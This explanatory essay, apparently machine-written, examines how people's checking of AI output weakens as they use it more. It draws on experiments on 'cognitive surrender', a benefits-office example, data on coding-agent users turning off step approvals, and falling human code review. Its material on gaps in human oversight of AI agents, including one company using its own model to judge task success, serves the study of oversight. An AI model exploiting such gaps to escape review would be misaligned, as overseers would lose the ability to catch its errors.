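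Bainbridge argues that operators will not monitor a system effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time, and that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because people so rarely have to intervene. A NASA presentation on automation adds that failures cause greater problems the more a system has automated. For example, if software only gathers documents for an official, she can notice that one is missing, but if it also decides the claim, perhaps nobody will have looked at the documents.

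*The ironies of human factors* (2025) questions how specialists have responded to such problems. They tend to treat variation in people's performance as a liability to remove or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. This is a useful warning for an office tempted to make checking a fixed routine. An official who spends an hour on one odd letter and a minute on the next file is hard to manage, but she may find a kind of error that the checklist omits.

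### Relying on someone else's check

People sometimes reduce their effort when they share a task with a colleague or a machine. If two officials independently review every refusal and each catches half the errors, together they catch 75 per cent. If each checks less carefully because the other is also checking, and catches only 30 per cent, together they catch 51 per cent. That is about as many as one official would catch working alone, but the office pays for two. They catch even fewer if they tend to miss the same errors, as they might if the same supervisor trained them.

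Experiments in aviation give some reason to take this seriously, because teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that automated devices had failed to detect. An office can limit the effect by not telling the second official whether a colleague has already approved the file. It could also make each official responsible for different evidence, such as payslips for one and medical letters for the other. This gives up the second chance to catch an error, but neither official can assume that the other has checked the same evidence.

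### What would make checking rise with trust

People can check software more as they come to trust it more, if the stakes also rise. Offices are likely to give trusted software more important work. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent, and the office starts using it for decisions in which a mistake costs the claimant £6,000 instead of £2,000. If a check catches half of the errors, the expected saving from each check rises from £20 to £30. The office then has good reason to check each decision more carefully, even though it also has good reason to trust the software more. It may not do so if its managers think only of the lower error rate and forget that the loss from each mistake has tripled.

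Trust can also increase the number of checks while reducing the share of decisions that are checked. An office that checks half of 1,000 decisions makes 500 checks. If it comes to trust the software, uses it for 10,000 decisions and checks a tenth of them, it makes 1,000 checks. The office could truthfully report that it had doubled its checks, even though the number of unchecked decisions had risen from 500 to 9,000.

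Making checks cheaper would help whatever the official thinks of the software. If the screen showed the line of the payslip behind each recommendation, a check might cost £5 instead of £15. Checking would then be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.5 per cent, so an official who believed the rate was 1 per cent would keep checking. The NASA presentation proposes this kind of transparency to reduce the harm from failures without losing the benefits of automation. Bainbridge was less hopeful about better displays, because operators will not watch a display if the computer is very unlikely to fail. Showing the payslip line will not be enough to make an official look at it, though it could help her if she does.

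Requiring people to check everything can also fail to make them check carefully. Managers have long made operators keep logs to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An official can likewise tick a box marked "file read" without taking in what the file says. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

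An office could instead choose files for checking at random, at a rate that does not depend on how officials feel about the software. Finding fewer mistakes would then no longer lead to fewer checks. The office could also add invented claims with known mistakes to the queue, to measure officials' checking and perhaps encourage it. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The office can avoid some of this loss of trust by telling officials that the queue contains test cases and identifying each one afterwards. An official who misses one then learns about her own checking and has no reason to blame the software for the planted mistake.

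Officials could also decide some claims without any recommendation. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency, and presents a computer simulation that reproduces the effect. Suppose an official decided every twentieth claim this way and saw the software's answer only after her own was final. She would decide 50 out of 1,000 claims unaided, which would take twelve and a half hours at 15 minutes each. If the software had a 2 per cent error rate, it would be wrong about only about one of those 50, so her results would reveal little about its accuracy unless the office pooled them with her colleagues' results. The more immediate benefit would be to her own skill, because she would regularly have to judge claims from the evidence.

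## What experiments find when the AI is wrong

Researchers test how well people catch an AI's mistakes by planting errors in its output and counting how many of those errors people reject. Participants accept many wrong answers. It is harder to work out how many mistakes they would have made without the AI, and harder still to show that they accepted the wrong answers because they trusted it.

### How much wrong advice people accept

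In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious price for the ball is ten cents, but the correct price is five. Some participants had a chatbot beside each puzzle, which they could question freely or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always confidently and with a short explanation.

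In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory, 238 with access to the chatbot and 121 without. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Average confidence was 65.3 out of 100 without the chatbot and 77.0 with it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

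Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool to help with her own reasoning. To tell the two apart, they examined cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Across the three experiments, people repeated its wrong answer in 73.2 per cent of these cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7 per cent, people rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which counts as offloading. In the rest, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

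By this measure, someone who carefully works out that the ball costs ten cents and then gets the same wrong answer from the chatbot counts as having surrendered, even though she checked. Many people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first.

The random assignment allows a better estimate of the harm. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. People consulted it in 52.8 per cent of cases. If it did no harm in the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when consulted, or roughly one puzzle in four. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the figure of 79.8 per cent suggests.

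The results of *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) need a similar correction. In the study, 295 people online judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. People who thought an AI had made the predictions agreed with 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones on average, or 45 per cent. But in an earlier study without predictions, people misjudged about a third of faces, so they would have given the same wrong answer on about 13 of the 40 without seeing the predictions. The wrong predictions seem to have misled people on about five faces, and the right ones helped them on about four. These estimates are rough because they compare two separate groups of volunteers. Overall accuracy was 66 per cent, much the same as without predictions.

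Participants in this experiment also misjudged how much they relied on the predictions. Those who said they had always used them agreed with only about 50 of the 80. If officials are similar, a manager will not learn much by asking them how often they follow the software.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

The benefits official has a queue to clear, so it matters whether hurried people accept more wrong answers. In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle, expecting this to make them rely more on the chatbot. The time limit clearly made the puzzles harder, since accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. But people with the limit consulted the chatbot about as often as those without it, and they followed its wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for the others.

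An analysis that pools the three experiments finds that time pressure shifted people from offloading to surrender, mostly because hurried people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to solve the puzzle themselves. Shaw and Nave also counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out. A hurried official might therefore reject the software's mistakes as often as an unhurried one but replace more of them with mistakes of her own.

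The third experiment, with 450 people, was designed to make participants more careful. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had solved each puzzle. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among the others, but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they asked for. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent against 87.6 per cent, so they had become more selective, not simply more suspicious.

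Everyone who could earn money also received feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. This matters for the benefits office, which could in principle easily reward accuracy but could not tell an official whether she was right until someone reworked the case. Part of the improvement also had little to do with the chatbot. On a puzzle without it, 64.2 per cent of the people with rewards and feedback found the answer, compared with 42.4 per cent of the others, so the people with rewards and feedback were probably thinking harder about everything.

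The third experiment also asked people how sure they were after each puzzle. They were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. People were somewhat more likely to be right when they felt surer, but an official who opens a file only when she feels unsure would still miss many errors.

### Whether an AI label changes what people correct

None of this shows that people treat an AI differently from a human adviser. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether they do with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, so nobody needed expertise to see that the mark was wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to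 either a colleague or an AI system, and each teacher then gave her own mark.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The difference was about 14 per cent, or 22 per cent after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between teachers and counties. When the 5 was too lenient, they found no significant difference between the two labels, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

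A harsh mark is like a wrong refusal because the person being assessed bears the loss. If officials behaved like these teachers, they would correct an unfair refusal less fully when it came from software than when it came from a colleague. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence but do not give it the same credit for leniency.

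The label still accounts for only a small part of the error. The harsh mark of 5 was three points too low, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it missed the fair mark by almost 1.5 points, even with the right answers in front of them. Seeing any mark first may have pulled their own marks towards it, but the experiment cannot confirm this because every group saw the 5 before marking.

Pearson and colleagues also told some participants that the predictions about faces came from an AI and others that they came from people. On average, the AI group agreed with 48.4 of the 80 predictions and the human group with 46.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a small-to-medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

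The two results are compatible. Judging a face as real or fake is neither harsh nor lenient, so an effect limited to harsh judgements would not appear. Repetition may also matter. People who judged 80 faces could form an opinion of the predictions, whereas each teacher saw a single mark and had little besides the label to judge it by. An official who has used the same software for years is more like the people judging faces, except that she rarely finds out which of its recommendations were wrong.

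Shaw, quoted by Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, points out another limit of such experiments. They show people an answer and say it came from an AI, but don't let them decide whether, when and how to consult a real one. Both experiments with labels have this limit. It matters less for the benefits office, where the recommendation appears on the official's screen whether or not she asks for it.

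Expertise did not protect the teachers, and Digital Health Insights reports a similar result for doctors, from research led by Aranzazu Viñas at the University of the Basque Country. In one of the experiments, patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, but the doctors failed to notice that it did nothing. The doctors also spotted an AI's errors in classifying patients about as poorly as lay people had in an earlier study.

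### Whether trust is the reason

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The odds of following a wrong answer were 3.47 times as high for people one standard deviation higher in trust, which is roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth. If the average person had a 50 per cent chance of following a wrong answer, the more trusting person would have a 78 per cent chance, with a plausible range of 64 to 87 per cent. In the pooled data, the accuracy of people with more trust also depended more on whether the chatbot was right, with an odds ratio of 2.81.

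This is a strong association, but Shaw and Nave measured trust without manipulating it, and they measured it after the puzzles. Trust may have led people to follow the chatbot, or following it may have led them to report more trust. In the first experiment nobody learned which answers were wrong, so people who had copied several wrong answers could reasonably think the chatbot had helped them.

Some other characteristic might cause people both to trust AI and to copy its answers. A dislike of hard thinking, for example, might do this. Shaw and Nave measured how much people enjoy thinking and how well they reason. In the first experiment, both measures correlated at most weakly with trust, so neither can explain much of the association. Their data can't rule out other explanations, such as a long habit of using chatbots or a low opinion of one's own mathematics.

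Intelligence was also a strong predictor. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had less than a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer. An office might reduce over-reliance as well by making claims easier to reason about as by making its officials less trusting.

Pearson and colleagues found a weaker association between attitudes and performance. People with fewer negative feelings about AI were slightly worse at telling real faces from fake ones. This held among those who thought the predictions came from an AI, but not clearly among the others. Because half of the predictions were wrong, judging the faces correctly was equivalent to telling good predictions from bad ones. A second scale, which measured positive feelings about AI, had no such association. The researchers again asked about attitudes after the task.

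In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined how trust might lead to errors. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after showing them an AI's prediction. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw which features of the car had influenced each prediction. Over the twelve cars, people on average gave up one right answer for a wrong prediction and corrected only 0.6 mistakes of their own.

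Matschak and colleagues describe a chain of effects that begins with explanations making the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both views were associated with giving up more right answers. But only the explanations were randomly assigned. The later links are correlations among people's answers to a questionnaire after the task, and between those answers and what they had done during it.

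The direct comparison shows weaker links than the chain suggests. Seeing explanations correlated at only about 0.10 with trust, with holding the AI responsible and with giving up right answers. With 200 people, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.14 to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment therefore shows that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but not that they raised trust or caused more errors.

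It suggests another reason people might check less. Holding the AI responsible had a correlation of 0.32 with giving up right answers, slightly higher than the 0.26 for trust. An official who thinks any mistake will be the software's fault may approve its decisions without checking them, even if she expects it to be wrong quite often.

Goulas and colleagues also asked teachers what they thought of the grader. They attribute almost three-quarters of the label's effect on harsh marks to how able teachers thought the grader was. That would make sense only if teachers had rated a harsh AI as more able than a harsh colleague, but elsewhere the article reports that they rated the AI as less able in both cases. On average, the teachers were also slightly unwilling to let an AI grade students at all, so a generally favourable attitude to AI is unlikely to explain why they changed its harsh marks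 less.

| Experiment | What the researchers assigned at random | What this shows about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Access to the chatbot, whether it was right, time limits, rewards with feedback | Wrong answers from a chatbot lower accuracy, and rewards with feedback lead people to reject more of them |
| Goulas and colleagues | Whether the mark came from an AI or a colleague, and whether it was harsh or lenient | Teachers correct a harsh mark less if they think an AI gave it |
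| Pearson and colleagues | Whether the predictions came from an AI or from people | No detectable effect of the source |
| Matschak and colleagues | Whether people saw explanations | Explanations make an AI seem more transparent |

The researchers did not assign participants' level of trust in any of these experiments, so none shows that trust causes over-reliance. Labeling a source as AI comes closest to doing so, but the label may change several things at once, including how competent the source seems and who will get the blame.

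A better test would be the one proposed earlier, in which only one group hears that the software has an excellent record. Goulas and colleagues suggest something similar. Researchers could measure trust before the task begins, to confirm that the information had changed it, and then record both what people decide and whether they look at the evidence. If people with more trust looked at the evidence less often and missed more errors, this would support the claim that trust reduces scrutiny. If their trust rose but they looked just as often, this would count against the claim.

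Even this test would leave some doubt, because an official who hears that the software has an excellent record might conclude that her manager wants her to accept its recommendations, and might check less for that reason. Researchers could run a second experiment that raises trust in a different way, for example by letting people watch the system solve a series of cases correctly. If both methods had the same effect, a manager's wishes would be a less likely explanation.

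### People who reject good advice

Making people more sceptical of AI is not always the remedy, because they often avoid an algorithm's advice even where it would help, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, credits Dietvorst and colleagues with showing in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, a tendency called algorithm appreciation. Irlenbusch concludes that neither tendency is general and that people's reliance on AI varies with the situation.

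Whether people trust an AI too much or too little may depend a lot on whether they see its errors. In the benefits office, the staff who answer the telephone hear from claimants whom the software has wrongly refused, but never from the thousands whose claims it handled properly, so they might come to distrust it too much. The officials who sign the decisions see almost none of its errors and might trust it too much. The two groups' average trust could still look well calibrated.

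Irlenbusch notes that people may object to using an accurate system on principle, out of concern for human agency or dignity. Such an objection need not involve a mistake about the system's accuracy. An official might insist on reading every refusal of a claim because she thinks claimants are owed a human decision. She would count as under-reliant whenever she overruled a correct recommendation, but better information about the software would not answer her objection.

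Professionals also underuse AI when the stakes are familiar to them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested radiologists with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they could see for themselves.

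Independence matters because two opinions should count for less when they are based on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks disease is as likely as not, then sees a shadow on a scan and raises the odds of disease to four to one, or 80 per cent. The AI detects the same shadow and gives the same odds. If she treats its prediction as new evidence, she multiplies the two and gets sixteen to one, or 94 per cent. But if the AI has detected nothing she missed, the chance is still 80 per cent. She can therefore be too sure when the AI agrees with her and still give it too little weight when it has detected something she missed, and telling her to trust it more, or less, would correct only one of these errors.

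Rejecting advice doesn't necessarily mean distrusting its source, either. Researchers interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy about another experiment, on checking facts with AI, said people may give an AI too little weight because they underestimate its accuracy or because they overestimate the quality of their own information. Overconfidence in their own information explained most of the problem in that experiment. An official could also have an accurate view of the software and still overrule it too often because she overrates her ability to judge a doctor's letter.

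### When it would be better to follow the AI

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that performs better than people can be the best policy. Their figures support this. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent of puzzles when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. If people would use the chatbot in the same way however often it was right, we can use these figures to predict how they would do with better or worse chatbots.

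| Share of the chatbot's answers that are right | Puzzles solved without it | Puzzles solved with it, used as in the experiment | Puzzles solved by copying every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 70% | 46% | 59% | 70% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 90% |

People do slightly better on average with a chatbot that is wrong half of the time than they do alone. This is partly because they would often have given the same wrong answers anyway, so a chatbot whose errors were less like their own might do more harm. If the chatbot is right more than about 52 per cent of the time, people would do better by copying every answer than by using it as they did in the experiment. At 90 per cent, they fail to solve about a quarter of the puzzles that they could have solved by copying, mostly because they often do not ask the chatbot.

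An experiment in which half the advice is wrong is therefore good at revealing over-reliance, but it makes accepting advice look more foolish than it usually is. If errors were rarer, people might also become less watchful, as earlier work on vigilance suggests, and accept a larger share of the fewer wrong answers they saw. The rates in these experiments are therefore not reliable forecasts for software that is right 98 per cent of the time.

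Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the radiologists' mistakes that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgement properly, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. In the benefits office, officials would still read only the refusals and the handwritten claims, but they would decide them without seeing a recommendation, so they would have no advice to over-rely on.

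## How developers' checking changes as they use AI more

In experiments, researchers know which answers are wrong because they planted the errors, but they observe each person only briefly. Software companies have months or years of records of real work, including who approved or commented on each code change. Researchers can use these records to study whether people check an AI tool less as they gain experience with it, although the records don't identify mistakes.

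### Approving each step, or watching

A coding agent is a program that writes, runs and corrects code with little human help. The AI company Anthropic sells one called Claude Code, which asks for permission before each action unless the user turns these requests off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

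More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

One reading is that people who have seen the agent do well stop examining its actions, so more of its work goes unchecked. Anthropic prefers another reading, in which experienced users stop approving each step in advance but watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. Giving up approvals may also remove little scrutiny if people were approving nearly everything. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests, but careful users would also approve most requests if most of the actions were harmless.

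The interruptions are evidence that experienced users have not stopped checking entirely, because people rarely interrupt work they are not following. They are weaker evidence that users now watch the work instead of approving it, because the two averages do not show that the same people turn approvals off and interrupt more. Those who turned approvals off might seldom interrupt, while the others interrupt more. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, so if experienced users' turns contained more than 1.8 times as many actions as newcomers' turns, experienced users would be interrupting less often per action.

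Users make many interruptions for reasons other than checking the agent's work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32 per cent. They interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent.

Anthropic does not report the share of real errors that users catch, which would decide between the two readings. Its interruption rates are consistent with either. Suppose 32 per cent of interruptions are corrections in both groups, and each one catches a different mistake. Newcomers then catch a mistake in 1.6 per cent of turns and experienced users in 2.9 per cent. If the agent makes mistakes in 4 per cent of turns for both groups, newcomers catch 40 per cent of them and experienced users catch 72 per cent. But if experienced users attempt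 harder tasks and the agent makes mistakes in 10 per cent of their turns, they catch only 29 per cent.

Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. It adds that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so the pattern may differ in other fields. The analysis also covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced users, who had reached 750 sessions when the post appeared in February, had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to leave the agent alone from the start.

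Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the agent, and a rule requiring people to approve every action would make the product slower to use. In the same post, it argues that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". This doesn't mean the numbers are false, but outsiders would have more reason to accept Anthropic's reading of them if they could test it against the errors that users missed.

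Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session with an AI agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent needed less correction, they were right to intervene less. However, Anthropic used Claude, the model behind the agent, to judge whether the tasks had succeeded, so a mistake that both the staff and Claude missed would count as a success.

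A company could estimate the missing figure by tracing serious faults back to the sessions that produced them, then comparing sessions on similar tasks with and without step-by-step approval. It could also plant known mistakes in the agent's work, as the benefits office might do with invented claims.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Mistakes that a developer misses in an agent's work would matter less if colleagues found them later. Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues can review and approve or reject before it enters the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026.

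In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. Other changes may account for part of this increase. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI.

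The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

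Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of how much human review there was:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody besides the author reviewed rose ninefold. Pull requests also became longer, with the median growing from 35 to 61 changed lines. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra work went into approvals without comment. The records don't show whether such an approval followed a careful reading or just a click.

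When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the target was set, the AI-authored ones also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. These findings are evidence against the explanation that reviewers relaxed their checks because the code came from an AI.

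Workload explains the decline better, because the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Late in the period, the company also chose to start sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Trust may have reduced scrutiny at that point if managers thought the AI reviewer was good enough to replace human reviewers, but He and colleagues did not measure anyone's trust. A manager with little confidence in the tool might have done the same to clear the queue.

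### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly, and the proportion that developers merged stayed much the same. If human review had become much worse, more bad code might have got through and led to more reverts. He and colleagues take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not claim that review held up.

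The merge rate is inconclusive because lenient reviewers also approve most of what they see. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Some faults, such as unexploited security holes or hard-to-maintain code, take longer to appear than the study lasted. Less checking can also leave more errors undiscovered, as with the claims whose files nobody opens.

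A growing number of pull requests can also hide a decline in review. Suppose developers submit 100 difficult changes a month, eight of them faulty. Reviewers catch four of the faults, and developers later revert the other four changes, so the revert rate is 4 per cent. The next year, developers still submit 100 difficult changes a month, eight of them faulty, but they also submit 100 trivial changes with no faults. Reviewers now catch only two faults, and developers revert the other six changes. The revert rate falls to 3 per cent, although reviewers miss 50 per cent more faults.

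This probably overstates the problem at the company in the study, because the added pull requests were not mostly routine work. Still, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so reverts made up a smaller share of the total.

Developers may also have repaired faulty code instead of undoing it. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times by the same kind of estimate, faster than pull requests overall. Because He and colleagues could not see the company's records of reported bugs, they cannot tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They did find that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix, relative to a new feature, in the two weeks after merging their AI-authored code than after merging other code. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test misses faults that a colleague repaired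 or that surfaced later.

The company could test its reviews more directly by asking independent developers to look for faults in a random sample of merged code. It could then compare the faults in changes that people had commented on, approved without comment, or left to the AI reviewer. If the changes were similarly difficult, this would show how much human review still caught.

### The builders of AI as users of AI

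People who build AI systems also depend on AI-written code, so how they check it affects everyone who uses those systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. It finds traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period studied. The true share is probably higher, because AI-written code may leave no trace.

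Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it.

Review was rarest for "fleet operators", the study's term for a group that appears to use automation most heavily. Other people reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of this group's pull requests, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024. Much of the difference between fleet operators and other developers therefore existed before coding agents were in common use. Automation may still have caused the later fall, but a comparison that ignored the group's earlier habits would overstate automation's effect.

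*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own any of the code they were changing. Projects approved the AI-assisted work of these less established contributors faster, and with less scrutiny, than that of core members. The newcomers may have taken on smaller tasks, or maintainers may have read their changes without recording a formal review.

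### What developers say about trust

Stated trust and daily use differ widely. The newest large survey to ask about trust is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), run by a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of the 14,304 people who answered its question about AI output:

- 48.0 per cent trust it when they can easily verify it;
- 16.3 per cent trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions;
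- 16.3 per cent trust it only for low-risk tasks;
- 12.3 per cent do not trust it for most tasks;
- 6.6 per cent trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73 per cent of those who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. But only 20 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where mistakes would reach customers directly. Developers thus seem to limit their reliance on AI by choosing where to use it, as well as by checking what it produces.

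Stack Overflow reports that the share of respondents with some trust in AI output rose from 31 to 87 per cent in a year, but the answer options had changed. The 87 per cent includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. In 2025, the survey asked about trust in AI's accuracy, so somebody who trusted only what she could check might well have said that she distrusted AI. Libnanews' *Developers* notes that the respondents are volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruits partly through its own website and mailing list.

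Earlier surveys show more clearly that use can grow while trust falls. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of developers used AI tools in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. ADTmag (2026), a trade publication, reports that trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40 per cent in earlier years to 29 per cent in 2025.

Developers who distrust AI-written code do not always check it. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar. It found that 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's record). Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from a worrying result. "Always" is also a strict standard, because a developer who skipped checking only a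 spelling correction would not meet it.

Many developers also say that AI has given them more checking to do. In a survey of 28,945 developers by the software firm JetBrains, 58 per cent said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42 per cent said they had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is compatible with He and colleagues' findings, because total review work can rise while each change gets less attention. Making these developers more suspicious of AI would probably do little good unless their employers also gave them more time to review code or limited how much they were expected to submit.

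## Whether public confidence displaces official review

A software company can cut back its code reviews without asking anyone outside. A benefits office has less freedom, because claimants can appeal, journalists can publish their stories and ministers may have to answer for what went wrong. These pressures give the office a reason to check its decisions, and one worry about public trust in AI is that it would weaken them. The worry depends on four steps:

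1. The public becomes more confident in automated decisions.
2. People who trust the decisions contest them less often.
3. With fewer complaints and appeals, officials feel less pressure to check.
4. Public bodies then cut review, or keep it only as a formality.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Claimants might think better of the software but appeal just as often, because they still have rent to pay. Appeals might fall without any manager noticing. A manager might also cut review to save money while claimants complain as much as ever, so public confidence is not necessarily the cause when review falls.

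Some evidence suggests that officials respond to public opinion. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, a study of attitudes in the United Kingdom and Japan, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) describe public opinion as both constraining officials and giving them a mandate. In the Netherlands, controversy over automated detection of welfare fraud led to legal challenges and suspensions, and the British government withdrew an exam-grading algorithm in 2020 after an outcry. Where the public likes the idea of a system, officials have more freedom to introduce it, and early successes may win further support.

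These cases show that public anger can stop a system. They are much weaker evidence that public approval reduces checking, because someone can be glad that the benefits office uses software and still expect an official to read his file.

### Use is rising faster than trust

Americans have been using AI more without trusting it more. In March 2026, 21 per cent of the 1,397 adults polled for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. The figure was 22 per cent in April 2025, according to trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026), a difference well within the margin of error. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent.

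The polling centre AP-NORC (2026) later surveyed 1,036 American adults in July and August. It reports that confidence in AI-generated information had improved somewhat since 2024, but 49 per cent were not very or not at all confident that it was reliable. Daily chatbot use had grown from 6 to 11 per cent. The two polls asked different questions and compared different years, so both may be right. Trust could have risen between 2024 and early 2025 and then levelled off.

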